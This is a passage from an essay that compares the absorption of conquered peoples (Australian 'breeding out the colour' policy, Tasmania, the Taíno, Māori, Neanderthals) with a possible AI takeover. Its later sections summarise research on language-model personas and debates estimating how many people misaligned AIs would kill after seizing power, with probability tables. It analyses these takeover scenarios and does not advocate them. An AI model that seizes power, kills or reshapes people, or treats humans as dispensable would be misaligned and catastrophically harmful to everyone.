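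States kept only part of this idea in the Genocide Convention of 1948. An early draft included an article on cultural genocide, which covered acts such as banning a group's language, but delegates voted 25 to 16 to drop it. The final text lists killing, serious bodily or mental harm, living conditions meant to destroy the group, measures to prevent births, and the forcible transfer of the group's children to another group. The clause on children, which Greece proposed, is the main trace of Lemkin's concern with culture, since children who are taken away may survive but are lost to the group. The five acts count as genocide only if someone commits them with intent to destroy the group, in whole or in part, "as such". The Convention does not cover marriages that people enter freely, however many there are.

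### Australia's policy of absorption

Australian officials adopted absorption as a policy and discussed it openly. In April 1937 the heads of the state and territory agencies that controlled Aboriginal affairs met in Canberra. The minutes, the Commonwealth of Australia's *Aboriginal Welfare* (1937), begin with a resolution that the destiny of people of Aboriginal origin, "but not of the full blood", lay in their ultimate absorption by the rest of the population. The officials classified people by fractions of ancestry, using words that Australians now consider offensive, such as "half-caste" and "quadroon" (someone with one Aboriginal grandparent).

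A. O. Neville, the Commissioner of Native Affairs in Western Australia, wanted to absorb all Aboriginal people, including those with no white ancestors. He asked whether the country would have a million black people or would merge them with the whites and "eventually forget that there ever were any aborigines in Australia". He worried because their numbers were recovering. By his figures, the south-west of his state had 13,000 native people when British settlement began in 1829, 1,419 in 1901 and nearly 6,000 in 1937, and he expected 15,000 within 25 years. Cecil Cook, his counterpart in the Northern Territory, feared that the black population would absorb the whites within about fifty years unless the whites quickly absorbed it first. The timing fits Wolfe's argument, since these officials turned to absorption after disease and violence had stopped reducing the native population.

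Neville described his methods to the conference:

- His department needed charge of the children by the age of six. Western Australian law already allowed it to take any child from its mother at any age, whether or not she was married.
- The department could refuse marriages, and used this power to keep people of mixed descent from marrying people with only Aboriginal ancestors.
- From childhood, the state would treat "quadroons" as white.
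- When a young woman whom the department had sent out as a servant came back pregnant, it kept her for two years, took the child and sent her out to work again. The child, Neville said, "sometimes never sees her again".

He wanted the mixing to happen within marriage, and mentioned about 80 white men who lived happily with native wives. A new state law made it an offence for a white man to have sex with an Aboriginal woman outside marriage, and a dozen prosecutions were pending.

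Some other officials had doubts. J. W. Bleakley of Queensland wanted to limit mixing and help people still living in their own communities to regain their "racial pride". H. S. Bailey of Victoria said that young women sent to work among white people there came back pregnant or ill. The historian McGregor (2005) considers the policy's popular name, "breeding out the colour", an accurate description of its aim, which was to bring people of mixed descent into a nation that defined itself as white. In a passage from a later book, reproduced on the website Mixed Race Studies, he points out that the policy was meant to keep Australia white by encouraging the very mixing that believers in racial purity abhorred.

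The results fell far short of the plan. The Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission's *Bringing them Home* (1997), the report of a national inquiry into the removals, describes Western Australia's settlements as chronically short of money, and quotes a visitor who found too few staff at one of them, Moore River, and called it a dump. When an Anglican nun opened a children's home in Perth in 1933, Neville sent her the children with the lightest skin. The law forbade anyone over 21 with a quarter or less Aboriginal ancestry to associate with "natives", but nobody required white people to accept them. One witness, Millicent D., was four when officials took her from her parents in 1949 because she and her siblings could pass as white. Staff told her that her family didn't want her. They sent her to work on a farm, where the farmer raped her, and they took away the daughter she had in 1962.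 The matron later told her the girl was dead, but the daughter traced her in 1996.

By then officials had changed their language. Chesterman and Douglas distinguish biological absorption, which aimed to remove Aboriginal physical features, from social integration, under which Aboriginal people would give up their customs for those of other Australians. Western Australia moved from absorption to integration after Neville retired in 1940, but kept removing children. The inquiry estimated that governments took between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children nationally. The historian Robert Manne thinks the lower figure is more likely, and puts the total at 20,000 to 25,000 children over six decades.

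Neville's policy failed even by his own standard. The Noongar, the native people of the south-west, now number about 30,000, and more than 800,000 people identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in Australia's 2021 census. Some families did disappear into the white population, but nobody knows how many, because those who passed as white most successfully left little trace in the records.

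The 1997 inquiry concluded that the removals amounted to genocide, because officials intended to end Aboriginal people as a distinct group even if they thought this was good for the children. Critics reply that officials who meant to help did not intend to destroy the group. Also in 1997, Australia's High Court held that the Northern Territory's removal law had not authorised genocide. Neville plainly wanted the group to end, but it is less clear that this fits the Convention's meaning of "destroy", because its drafters had removed cultural genocide from the text.

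### Tasmania and the Taíno

Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British arrived in 1803. Within thirty years, violence and disease had killed nearly all of them, and the government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died. When Truganini, who had been moved there, died in Hobart in 1876, colonists announced that she was the last of her people. The Tasmanian Museum displayed her skeleton until 1947.

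But other Aboriginal Tasmanians survived. From early in the nineteenth century, sealers took Aboriginal women to the islands of Bass Strait, many of them by force. The women's descendants formed a community that continued to hunt young seabirds each season and make shell necklaces. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island and died in 1905, recorded songs in her own language on wax cylinders. Yet for much of the twentieth century, officials told the islanders that they were only "half-castes" or "descendants", and that there were no Aboriginal Tasmanians left.

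Mixing did keep this people going, which makes Tasmania one of the clearest exceptions to the pattern in mainland Spanish America, where most native survivors had few or no European ancestors. The story of extinction also helped to justify ignoring the survivors' claims, as Wolfe would predict, and the state did not return any substantial amount of land until 1995. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in 2021. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre, a community organisation, has long argued that many people who identify as Aboriginal have no Aboriginal ancestors, so the community now has to decide whose claims to accept.

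Historians long described the Taíno, the people the Spaniards met on Hispaniola, Puerto Rico and neighbouring islands, as extinct by the later sixteenth century. Ancient DNA has shown that they did not die out biologically. In 2018 geneticists published the genome of a woman who had died in the Bahamas about a thousand years earlier. She was closely related to the ancestors of Arawakan-speaking peoples in northern South America, and the native American parts of present-day Puerto Ricans' genomes closely resembled hers. *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations*, a survey of ancient and modern mitochondrial DNA, reports that some maternal lines found in Puerto Rico before 1492 continue among islanders today. *Reconstructing the Population Genetic History of the Caribbean*, a 2013 study of 330 people, traced the islanders' native ancestry to a source they share with inland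 Amazonian peoples.

DNA cannot show whether a woman in seventeenth-century Puerto Rico thought of herself as Taíno or taught her children to. As evidence of continuity, present-day Taíno organisations cite family memory, farming and healing practices, and the colonial officials' practice of counting people as "Indians" in Puerto Rico, which ended late in the eighteenth century. Critics such as the historian Gabriel Haslip-Viera regard the movement as a modern revival that plays down Puerto Ricans' African ancestry. Both sides can accept the genetic findings, because they disagree about whether a people survives only if its communal life is unbroken. If that is the test, the case for survival is much stronger for the Bass Strait islanders than for the Taíno.

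Other Caribbean peoples did better where they had somewhere to hide. Dominica's steep mountains sheltered native people and Africans escaping slavery. *Genetic ancestry, admixture, and population structure in rural Dominica* found that more native lineages survived there than on neighbouring islands. The Kalinago, Dominica's native people, also have a self-governing territory there. *Genetic Diversity in the Lesser Antilles and Its Implications for the Settlement* found native paternal lines among the Garifuna of St Vincent and in a native community in Trinidad, though from small samples. Colonial mixing mostly replaced native men's lines, so native paternal lines are better evidence than maternal ones that whole families survived the conquest.

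### Who counts as a member

The United States government and many tribes have defined membership by "blood quantum", the fraction of a person's ancestors who were native or belonged to the tribe. A quarter is a common minimum, and some tribes require a half. Others, including the Cherokee Nation, require only descent from someone on an official roll. Canada's 1985 rules had an effect similar to a one-half requirement, because a family lost its legal status as Indian after two successive generations in which one parent lacked status.

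Māori base tribal membership on *whakapapa*, or genealogy, so a person with one Māori great-grandparent can belong to that ancestor's tribe. For many purposes, New Zealand law used to define Māori as people with at least half Māori ancestry, but in 1974 parliament extended the definition to any descendant of a Māori.

An example shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose each of a people's 1,000 members marries an outsider and has two children who grow up, and their children and grandchildren do the same.

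| Generation | Descendants | Native ancestry of each | Members if one-half is required | Members if one-quarter is required | Members by descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 1,000 | all | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Children | 2,000 | 1/2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Grandchildren | 4,000 | 1/4 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,000 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |

The marriages and births are the same in every column, but by the great-grandchildren's generation the people has either vanished or grown eightfold, depending on the membership rule. The total native ancestry does not change, since 8,000 people with one-eighth each have as much between them as the 1,000 founders.

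Complete outmarriage is an extreme assumption, but a quarter rule also limits numbers when only some people marry out. If couples have two children on average, the total ancestry stays equal to that of the 1,000 founders. Each member must have at least a quarter, so there can never be more than 4,000 members, a limit that doesn't apply to membership by descent.

New Zealand had about 42,000 Māori in 1896, and many officials expected them to die out or blend into the white population. In the 2023 census, about 978,000 people reported Māori descent, most of whom also have European ancestors. Better health and high birth rates account for much of this growth, but a large share of these people would not count as Māori under a rule requiring at least half Māori ancestry. In the United States, the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe has required one-quarter tribal ancestry for enrollment since 1961. Its members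 voted to drop the requirement in a 2022 advisory referendum.

Counting by descent can hide other losses. Only about one in five Māori can hold a conversation in the Māori language, and the number of registered members does not show how many take part in tribal life. Some tribes also defend blood quantum as a way to keep distant relatives from claiming shares of land or income. Tribes are free to set that rule for their own membership, which is very different from officials in Perth deciding who was white.

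### Mestizaje as a national ideology

In twentieth-century Mexico, politicians and intellectuals made fusion the story of the nation's origin. José Vasconcelos, the education minister from 1921 to 1924, built rural schools and commissioned murals of Mexican history. In *La raza cósmica* (1925), he argued that Latin America was producing a "cosmic race" that would combine all the others. He was answering European and North American theorists who claimed that mixing caused degeneration, and his book gave mestizos a reason for pride. But he thought black people would gradually disappear as they chose lighter partners, and that Indigenous people had no future except through Latin civilisation.

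Mexican policy had been moving in that direction for decades. An 1856 law required corporate bodies, eventually including native villages, to turn their communal land into private property, and many villages lost it. Independent Mexico no longer needed native tribute, so its liberal leaders had less reason than the Spanish Crown to keep native communities going. Wolfe's argument fits this period much better than the colonial one. After the revolution of 1910, governments returned some of the land, but rural schools taught in Spanish and often punished children for speaking their own languages.

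The anthropologist Guillermo Bonfil Batalla attacked the official story in *México profundo* (1987). He argued that many Mexicans called mestizo are "de-Indianized" natives, whose families had to give up a native identity but kept much of the food, farming, medicine and village ritual that went with it. On this view, people with no Spanish ancestors can become mestizo by moving to a city or not teaching their children Nahuatl. Genetic studies partly support this, since many Mexican mestizos have mostly native ancestry. But Bonfil's division of the country into a deep native Mexico and an "imaginary" Western one doesn't fit the many families who live in both.

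Mexico's census figures for its indigenous population depend on the definition as much as tribal rolls do. In 1921 census-takers classified 29 per cent of the population as "pure" native. In 2020 about 7.4 million people aged three or over, or 6 per cent, spoke an indigenous language, while 23.2 million, or 19 per cent, considered themselves indigenous.

### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread there from Africa. The first draft of a Neanderthal genome showed in 2010 that the two groups had interbred, contrary to a 2004 paper called *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion*. Most people outside Africa have one or two per cent Neanderthal DNA. No one today is a Neanderthal, but Neanderthals have more than six billion living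 descendants, so they survived if having descendants is enough for survival.

Researchers disagree about whether interbreeding caused the disappearance or merely accompanied it. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, worked out how fast it could have happened. They imagine Neanderthal groups of constant size into which small numbers of modern humans arrive at regular intervals, each time replacing a fraction χ of the breeding adults. Neither kind of human has any advantage, and everyone interbreeds. After *j* arrivals, the share of Neanderthal gene variants left in the group is

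(1 − χ)^*j*

Amadei and colleagues calculate how long it would take for 99 per cent of individuals to have two modern human copies of a given gene, which happens when the Neanderthal share of copies falls to about 0.5 per cent. If newcomers replaced 2 per cent of the adults once a century, this would take about 262 arrivals, or some 26,000 years. They find that replacing 0.8 to 8 per cent of the adults each time would take 10,000 to 30,000 years, depending on the interval between arrivals.

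This shows that slow dilution is arithmetically possible, but it has problems as an explanation. Some estimates put the overlap of the two populations in Europe at only 5,000 or 6,000 years. By the same formula, completing the dilution in 5,000 years with one arrival per century would require newcomers to replace about 10 per cent of the adults each time, which is not small-scale migration. The model also implies that the last Neanderthals should have had mostly modern human ancestry. But a Neanderthal who lived in Croatia about 40,000 years ago had only about 2 per cent modern human ancestry, less than one who lived in Siberia some 80,000 years earlier. Amadei and colleagues suggest that the surviving pure groups were isolated exceptions. This is possible, but there is not yet genomic evidence of the mixed majority that the model needs.

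Other explanations need little or no interbreeding. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) showed that repeated migration from Africa and random births and deaths of whole groups could have replaced the Neanderthals even if neither population was superior. The University of Tübingen (2026) reported that mitochondrial DNA indicates a sharp fall in Neanderthal numbers between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago. Cosimo Posth, one of the researchers, thinks low genetic diversity and the isolation of small groups may have contributed to their disappearance.

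The geneticist Joshua Akey prefers to avoid the word "extinction" for Neanderthals. In The Brighter Side of News' *DNA evidence reveals that Neanderthals didn’t go extinct*, he says that they "were largely absorbed", and that the last of a shrinking population joined modern human communities. His team estimates that there were only about 2,400 breeding Neanderthals, revising an earlier estimate of 3,400. This combination of decline and absorption fits the evidence better than dilution alone. Something similar happened on Hispaniola, where interbreeding left descendants of a people that was already collapsing for other reasons.

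### Is fusion a good outcome?

Someone who cares only about individuals will judge fusion by how people lived and whether they had children. On that view, it was much better for Tasmanian women to have descendants than for their families to die out, and nothing of value is lost just because a grandchild uses a different name. Neville's policy was wrong, on the same view, because of what he did to mothers and children, and a policy that produced the same mixture without force would be harmless.

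On the other view, a people is worth something in itself, or its members have a right to continue it, so complete absorption is a loss even if every descendant is comfortable. This explains why Aboriginal Australians and Māori object to official plans to absorb them. But it is hard to call every loss of identity a tragedy, since nearly every living people owes its existence to one. The Taíno's own ancestors came from South America and replaced most of the earlier ancestry on the larger Caribbean islands, and hardly anyone mourns the Normans who became English.

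The Normans, however, kept their land and power and could have stayed Norman for longer if they had wished. The children at Moore River, Neville's largest southern settlement, had no such choice. Absorption seems objectionable mostly because of the force behind it and the loss of land and self-government that goes with it, and less because of the change of identity. The Māori show that a people can intermarry heavily and remain a people when it keeps its own institutions and rule about who belongs.

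The Neanderthals show that having many descendants is poor evidence of a good outcome on either view. Calling a fusion good requires knowing how the conquered generations lived and whether they could have refused it.

If having descendants is what counts, an AI conquest that left none would be worse than almost any conquest in human history. If peoples are what count, some human conquests were already total losses for the conquered, and an AI conquest would differ mainly by ending every people at once. Descendants matter on this view too, because they can sometimes recover a language, a name or a piece of land generations later. Aboriginal Tasmanians did so a century after the colonists had announced their extinction.

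## Which human traits made fusion possible, and do AI systems share them?

According to the argument about AI, fusion resulted from traits that all people share and AI systems lack. The obvious one is the ability to have children together, but it took several other traits for mixed children to become a mixed society. AI systems lack some of these traits entirely but have something quite close to others.

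### Children, partners and kin

People from any two human populations can have children together. Neanderthals and modern humans could too, even after living apart for about half a million years. No AI system can have a child with a person, so proposals to join people and machines physically would have to work in some other way.

Interbreeding alone does little to bring groups together. Female chimpanzees usually leave the group they grew up in and breed in a neighbouring one, yet the groups remain hostile and sometimes kill each other's members. The primatologist Bernard Chapais attributes the difference in humans to lasting bonds between mates, the recognition of relatives on the father's side, and the fact that either sex may move away to marry. Grueter and White (2014), in *On the emergence of large-scale human social integration*, explain how these traits work together. Couples stay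 together, so people know who a child's father is, and his relatives treat the child as theirs. A woman who has moved away keeps in touch with her parents and brothers, who now have grandchildren and nephews in another group. Her husband gets to know her family, and attacking the neighbouring group would now mean attacking relatives.

Conquest often broke these links. Cortés kept his mestizo son and daughter away from their mothers, and most Spanish fathers never acknowledged their mestizo children. A man who lived with a village woman for a few years and then left effectively had no in-laws, whatever he had felt for her.

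Some people become attached to chatbots, and a chatbot can write affectionate replies. It is unclear whether anything like attachment lies behind those replies. Even if it does, the relationship differs from marriage because one model talks with millions of people at once and the company that runs it can alter or withdraw it, so no family can claim it as a relative. Kinship protected very few of the conquered, though, and a system that cared even slightly about everyone it dealt with would protect many more.

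Care for one's own children has no good counterpart in AI. The closest thing to an AI system's child would be a copy or a successor model. A mestizo child gave a conqueror a reason to care about someone partly on the other side. An AI's concern for its successors would give it no such reason unless those successors were in some sense people's children too, as the economist Robin Hanson believes they would be.

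### Marrying out or being killed out

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor argued in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* that small groups surrounded by enemies had to choose between marrying outside the group and being killed off. He had collected the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and counted how often one custom went with another. His tables covered customs such as where couples lived and whether a man could speak to his mother-in-law, but he supported his claim about survival with reasoning and examples.

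One of his informants, a Mr Aldridge, described marriages that won a man's loyalty to his wife's people without bringing peace between the two groups. In the tribes around Maryborough in Queensland, Aldridge reported, a man who married a woman from far away usually joined her people and fought for them if they went to war with his own. Aldridge had watched a father and son fight each other in this way, and believed the son would have killed his father if others had not stepped in.

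Later researchers have tested Tylor's idea with mixed results. Grueter and White cite a comparison of foraging societies that found war was relatively rare where more than 60 per cent of marriages linked different local communities. A 1979 comparison of societies that married out with societies that married in found no evidence that marrying out reduced feuding, and a study of the Tauna Awa of New Guinea found no pacifying effect either. The Mae Enga, also of New Guinea, told an anthropologist that they married the people they fought.

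Grueter and White then ran their own test on a standard sample of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies. They asked whether the frequency of war between communities of the same society depended on trade in food, intermarriage, war against outsiders, and whether couples lived with the husband's family. They adjusted for similarities between neighbouring societies and filled in missing data. Intermarriage had no detectable effect, trade came close to having one, and war against outsiders had a strong effect in combination with where couples lived. But communities of the same society usually share a language and customs, so the test provides little evidence about marriages between strangers. It also can't separate cause from effect where people marry their enemies to end a war.

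To separate cause from effect, Benzell and Cooke (2021) studied European monarchs from 1495 to 1918 in *A Network of Thrones*. Rulers were often related through a third person, such as an aunt of one who was also a cousin of the other. When such a relative died for reasons unrelated to politics, the tie between the rulers weakened. Benzell and Cooke found that wars then became substantially more frequent and longer. The share of monarchs with kinship ties tripled over the period, which they think helps explain why European wars became less frequent.

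This is the best evidence that in-laws can keep the peace, but it comes from rulers of roughly equal standing who could all hurt one another. A defeated lord of Tlaxcala had much less to offer a son-in-law. Nor did the ties prevent the First World War, in which the British king fought his first cousin, the German emperor. A summary by the American Economic Association attributes the effect partly to royal brides, who could act as hostages, representatives or spies at foreign courts. None of these roles strictly requires kinship, so people and AI systems might find substitutes in trade or bargaining.

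A common enemy can also unite people. Grueter and White repeat an example from Peter Turchin, who studies how large societies form. European settlers in North America quarrelled over religion and origin until native peoples resisted their expansion. The settlers then began to see themselves as "white people", uniting at the expense of those they were displacing.

### Language, customs and the turnover of generations

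People can learn a stranger's language, as Malintzin did, and children do so easily. Current AI systems already read and write all the major human languages and know a great deal about the customs of the people who speak them. People and AI therefore do not face the language barrier that may have kept conquerors and conquered apart.

Sharing a language makes fusion easier but does not bring it about. Spaniards and Native Americans had children together before they could talk to each other, and the Manchu bannermen remained a separate people even after they came to speak Chinese.

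Generational turnover may have mattered more. The Normans who had taken England's land died, and their great-grandchildren, who had no memories of the fighting, grew up among English neighbours. They had little reason to insist on the distinction between Norman and English, and could stop making it without any formal decision.

AI companies replace their models much faster than human generations turn over, so turnover itself is not an obstacle to fusion. But a new model doesn't grow up in a household with a human grandmother. Its developers choose which of the old model's traits to keep, and future AI systems might make that choice themselves. A powerful system might also keep the same aims indefinitely. A reader of Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about AI takeover, expects AI values to become more fixed as systems grow more capable. An AI that considered people worthless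 would then keep that view, with no later generation to forget the reasons for it. Fixed aims would also preserve goodwill, though, which human conquerors sometimes let lapse, as the Spaniards did when they broke their treaties with native allies.

### Fathers who owned their children

Slavery is the clearest evidence that these traits were not enough. In 1662 Virginia's assembly cited doubts about whether the children of Englishmen and black women should be slave or free. It ruled that children born in the colony would be "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother", so the children of enslaved women belonged to their mothers' owners. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother* (2020) explains that English common law had usually given a child the father's status, and that the act let owners reproduce their own labour force.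 The legislators also disapproved of these unions, and the same law doubled the fines for any Christian who had sex outside marriage with a black man or woman.

The doubts probably arose partly from the case of Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an Englishman and an African woman. In the 1650s she sued for her freedom on the grounds that her father was free and that she was a baptised Christian, and she won. The 1662 act removed the first ground for later claimants. An act of 1667, also printed in *Virginia Slave Laws, 1660s*, removed the second by declaring that baptism did not free a slave. Children of these unions born in Virginia could share a father, a language and a religion with free colonists and still be property.

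Thomas Jefferson is the best-known father of such children. Most historians accept that he had several with Sally Hemings, an enslaved woman who was also his dead wife's half-sister. Seven of the children's eight great-grandparents were white, but the children were still slaves. Jefferson let two of the four who grew up leave his estate and freed the other two in his will, but he never freed Hemings. He did more for these children than most owners in his position did for theirs. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that masters often sold their own mixed children because their wives could not bear to see them.

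African Americans today have, on average, about a fifth to a quarter European ancestry, most of it from men. Genetically, this resembles the pattern in Mexico and Medellín. But although many children of mixed descent were born in the southern states, Black and white southerners did not become one society. State laws kept the racial boundary in place for grandchildren and great-grandchildren, long after their African ancestry had stopped being visible.

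Law made the difference, since the fathers' biology was the same everywhere. Under Spanish law too, the child of an enslaved mother was a slave, so a Spaniard in Mexico could have a free child by a native woman and an enslaved child by an enslaved African woman in the same town. Under Islamic law, by contrast, if a man acknowledged a child by his own slave, the child was free and legitimate. He could no longer sell the mother, and she became free when he died. Most of the Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from Baghdad, were sons of enslaved women.

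Shared biology and social instincts only partly explain fusion. Without them there would have been no mixed children, but whether a father's feelings helped his child depended heavily on whether the law recognised the child and on what the father stood to gain from ownership. An AI system would lack the protection of a father's feelings, though that protection often failed. This also means that an AI with human social instincts could still treat people as property if it profited from doing so.

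### What language models take from human writing

The best argument that AI systems are not strangers to us comes from how developers make them. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, nearly all of it written by people. They then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. A conquistador grew up knowing nothing of Nahuatl, Aztec religion or Mexico's existence, but a language model learns from human law, jokes, love letters and moral arguments before anyone uses it.

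The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, is one account of what a language model learns. Working out what sort of person is writing helps predict what they will write next, so pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's writing. On this account, the Assistant inherits fragments of its values from many speakers, perhaps including values that nobody intended, so developers don't choose its values from scratch.

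Several experiments of 2026 support parts of this picture:

- For *Whether, Not Which* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers to detect emotional content from a model's internal activity. The classifiers did as well on models that had only been through pretraining as on finished assistants, so the later training had reshaped the encoding of emotion without creating it.
- For *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers looked for directions in a model's internal activity that go with a trait, such as being evil, and pushed the activity along them to see if the trait grew stronger. They did this at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters. The directions appeared early and stayed stable. Another AI model scored the responses.
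- For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models further on third-person stories about human characters. The stories gave no direct evidence of what kind of character the Assistant was, yet it could take on the characters' traits and behaviour.

The story experiment matters most here because it concerns what a model does when nobody has asked it to play a part. A person who reads about a kind character can portray kindness without becoming kinder, but in the experiment some of the portrayal carried over into the model's ordinary behaviour. In related work cited in the study, emotion-related patterns drawn from stories about people predicted the Assistant's preferences, and altering the patterns changed those preferences. Something in these systems goes beyond acting on request, but a disposition that a batch of stories can alter is much less settled than a parent's attachment to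 a child.

Other work shows how wide the gap between portrayal and disposition can be. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) offers a way to write it down. Let *θ* stand for the trained model, *c* for the instructions that request a character, *x* for the situation and *y* for the model's reply. Let *s* be a score for how strongly the reply shows some trait *p*, such as cruelty. The model's expected expression of the trait is then

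E_p(*θ*; *c*, *x*) = the average of *s*_p(*x*, *y*) over the replies *y* that model *θ* gives to *x* under instructions *c*

The same model can have a low value under its ordinary instructions, which describes its default disposition, and a high value when *c* asks for a cruel character, which describes what it can portray. Likewise, a moving reply to a request for a kind character shows very little about how the system behaves without the request. The researchers were trying to make unwanted traits hard to bring out even on request, which matters because anyone who can write the instructions can choose the character.

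According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), assistant training also removes some of what made the pretrained model resemble people. The pretrained model is a mixture of many possible speakers and adjusts its personality to the conversation it is continuing. After assistant training, it keeps more or less the same personality in every context, which may be good for safety. Neither model has the dispositions of a typical person, because the pretrained model has no single character and the assistant has a narrow one designed by a company.

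These experiments measure what models write, or their internal activity while they write it. None tests how a system would treat people once it no longer needed them or had to answer to them, which is the situation after a conquest. Even if models fully acquired human dispositions, they might still treat people badly. Human writing includes both the Dominican friars who pleaded for the native people of the Caribbean and the colonists who worked those people to death in the gold mines, and all of them had human instincts. A system that took its character from the whole record could turn out like either group, and it would be in the conquerors' situation.

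### How much concern would be enough?

People's prospects are better if an AI needs to care about them only a little to let them survive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has long warned about AI, argues that a system with no concern for people could burn plants, animals and people as fuel, and that the earth would freeze if it used all of the sun's output. It would also have a reason to remove people because they might build a rival. The number of horses fell steeply after the car arrived, and those that remain survive because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having people around would spare them too, but Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

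Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disputes this in a comment. He puts the extra resources an AI would gain by killing people at somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth of the total. Most of that gain would come from not having to keep the earth habitable while it expands its industry. He guesses that keeping the earth habitable would delay the AI by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about 100 dollars a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, respecting the gods of religions they don't believe in, and treating fictional characters well. Any preference about people, for or against, would outweigh so small a gain. He knows of no plausible account of AI minds that would justify confidence that they won't care about people at all.

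Christiano still thinks there is about an even chance that a takeover would kill billions. He expects most of the danger to come from war between AI systems, in which a few days' lead could decide the outcome and each side might seize whatever people need to live. Systems too weak to win safely might also kill people, or threaten to, to make the rest surrender. Others might have goals that people could not survive, such as turning the earth into a data centre.

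The two men also argued about where concern comes from. Christiano noted that humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, and that they care slightly about weaker creatures. Soares believes that human kindness depended on many accidents of our past that machine learning will not repeat. Christiano replied that if many separate things made people kinder, some of them, or others like them, probably apply to AI as well. Developers train systems to imitate people and reward them for being kind. He accepted, however, that evolution largely stopped shaping people's instincts after they became clever, whereas developers go on training AI systems as they become cleverer. Any kindness that put a system at a disadvantage during that training would eventually disappear.

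Soares's second objection was that caring about people can take forms they would hate. He thinks that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would want to teach it about friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. Christiano answered that ordinary people try something else when they find their help is unwelcome. Colonial history gives Soares some support. The missionaries of Baja California and A. O. Neville in Western Australia broke up communities in the name of helping people. But their concern left people alive, which is what Christiano was arguing for. The exchange moved Soares slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep people and reshape them.

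In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized practically all power, other than through deals they then honoured. If that happened, he expects that about half of all living people would die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and they are useful mainly because he shows his reasoning.

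He begins with industrial expansion, which would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. Like Christiano, he estimates that sparing people would use less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources, since it would probably delay them by less than a month. He thinks it 85 per cent likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people, either because they cared a little or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient, were racing each other, or neglected such a minor wish. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is then 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70 per cent. He raises this a little because the AIs might care much more about people, or might not want to expand quickly.

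He then adds the chance that AIs would want people dead, and the deaths from the takeover, when killing might help the AIs win.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider loss of life |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

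The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds about 25 points and brings expected deaths to about half of all people. He counts as dead anyone whom the AIs change into a very different person without consent, so the total already includes some of the reshaping that Soares fears.

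The result depends mostly on the 85 per cent figure. One reader, who agreed with the structure of the argument, put the chance of AIs caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He gave concern that comes from training only one per cent, because he thought developers skilled enough to produce it would also have prevented the takeover. With 15 per cent in place of 85, the chance that a small motive exists and suffices falls from about 70 per cent to 12. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

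Nobody can settle this by measurement yet. The reader's argument about training seems too strong because it assumes that concern for people is all or nothing. The story experiments suggest that models pick up many human traits, good and bad, that their developers neither planned nor noticed. A system could be misaligned enough to seize power and still have some unplanned liking for people. Soares accepts that a tiny concern for something like humans is moderately likely, but he thinks a very capable AI would satisfy that concern with a copy that suited it better. On this evidence, Greenblatt's 85 per cent looks generous and the reader's one per cent looks much too low. Christiano and Greenblatt both say that the exact figure should make little difference to what people do now, since even the lower estimates involve an enormous number of deaths.

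### AIs as descendants

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, rejects the comparison with conquest. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that evolution makes creatures wary of rivals who exist alongside them but indulgent towards their own descendants, even very different ones. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and those who come after, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture, not DNA. People are now giving AI systems a taste for friendship, music, law and liberty, which those systems will pass on to the systems they help to build. He concludes that AIs are "literally our descendants" and that fighting them is an evolutionary mistake.

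He compares fear of AI to a proposal to stop anyone from leaving Earth in case the people of space one day outnumber those at home. He argues that before any space people exist, nobody can have a general reason to prefer one kind of descendant to another. The phrase "mind children" comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The idea has admirers in Silicon Valley. Spinney (2026) reports in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* that a dinner host there told AI researchers they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically.

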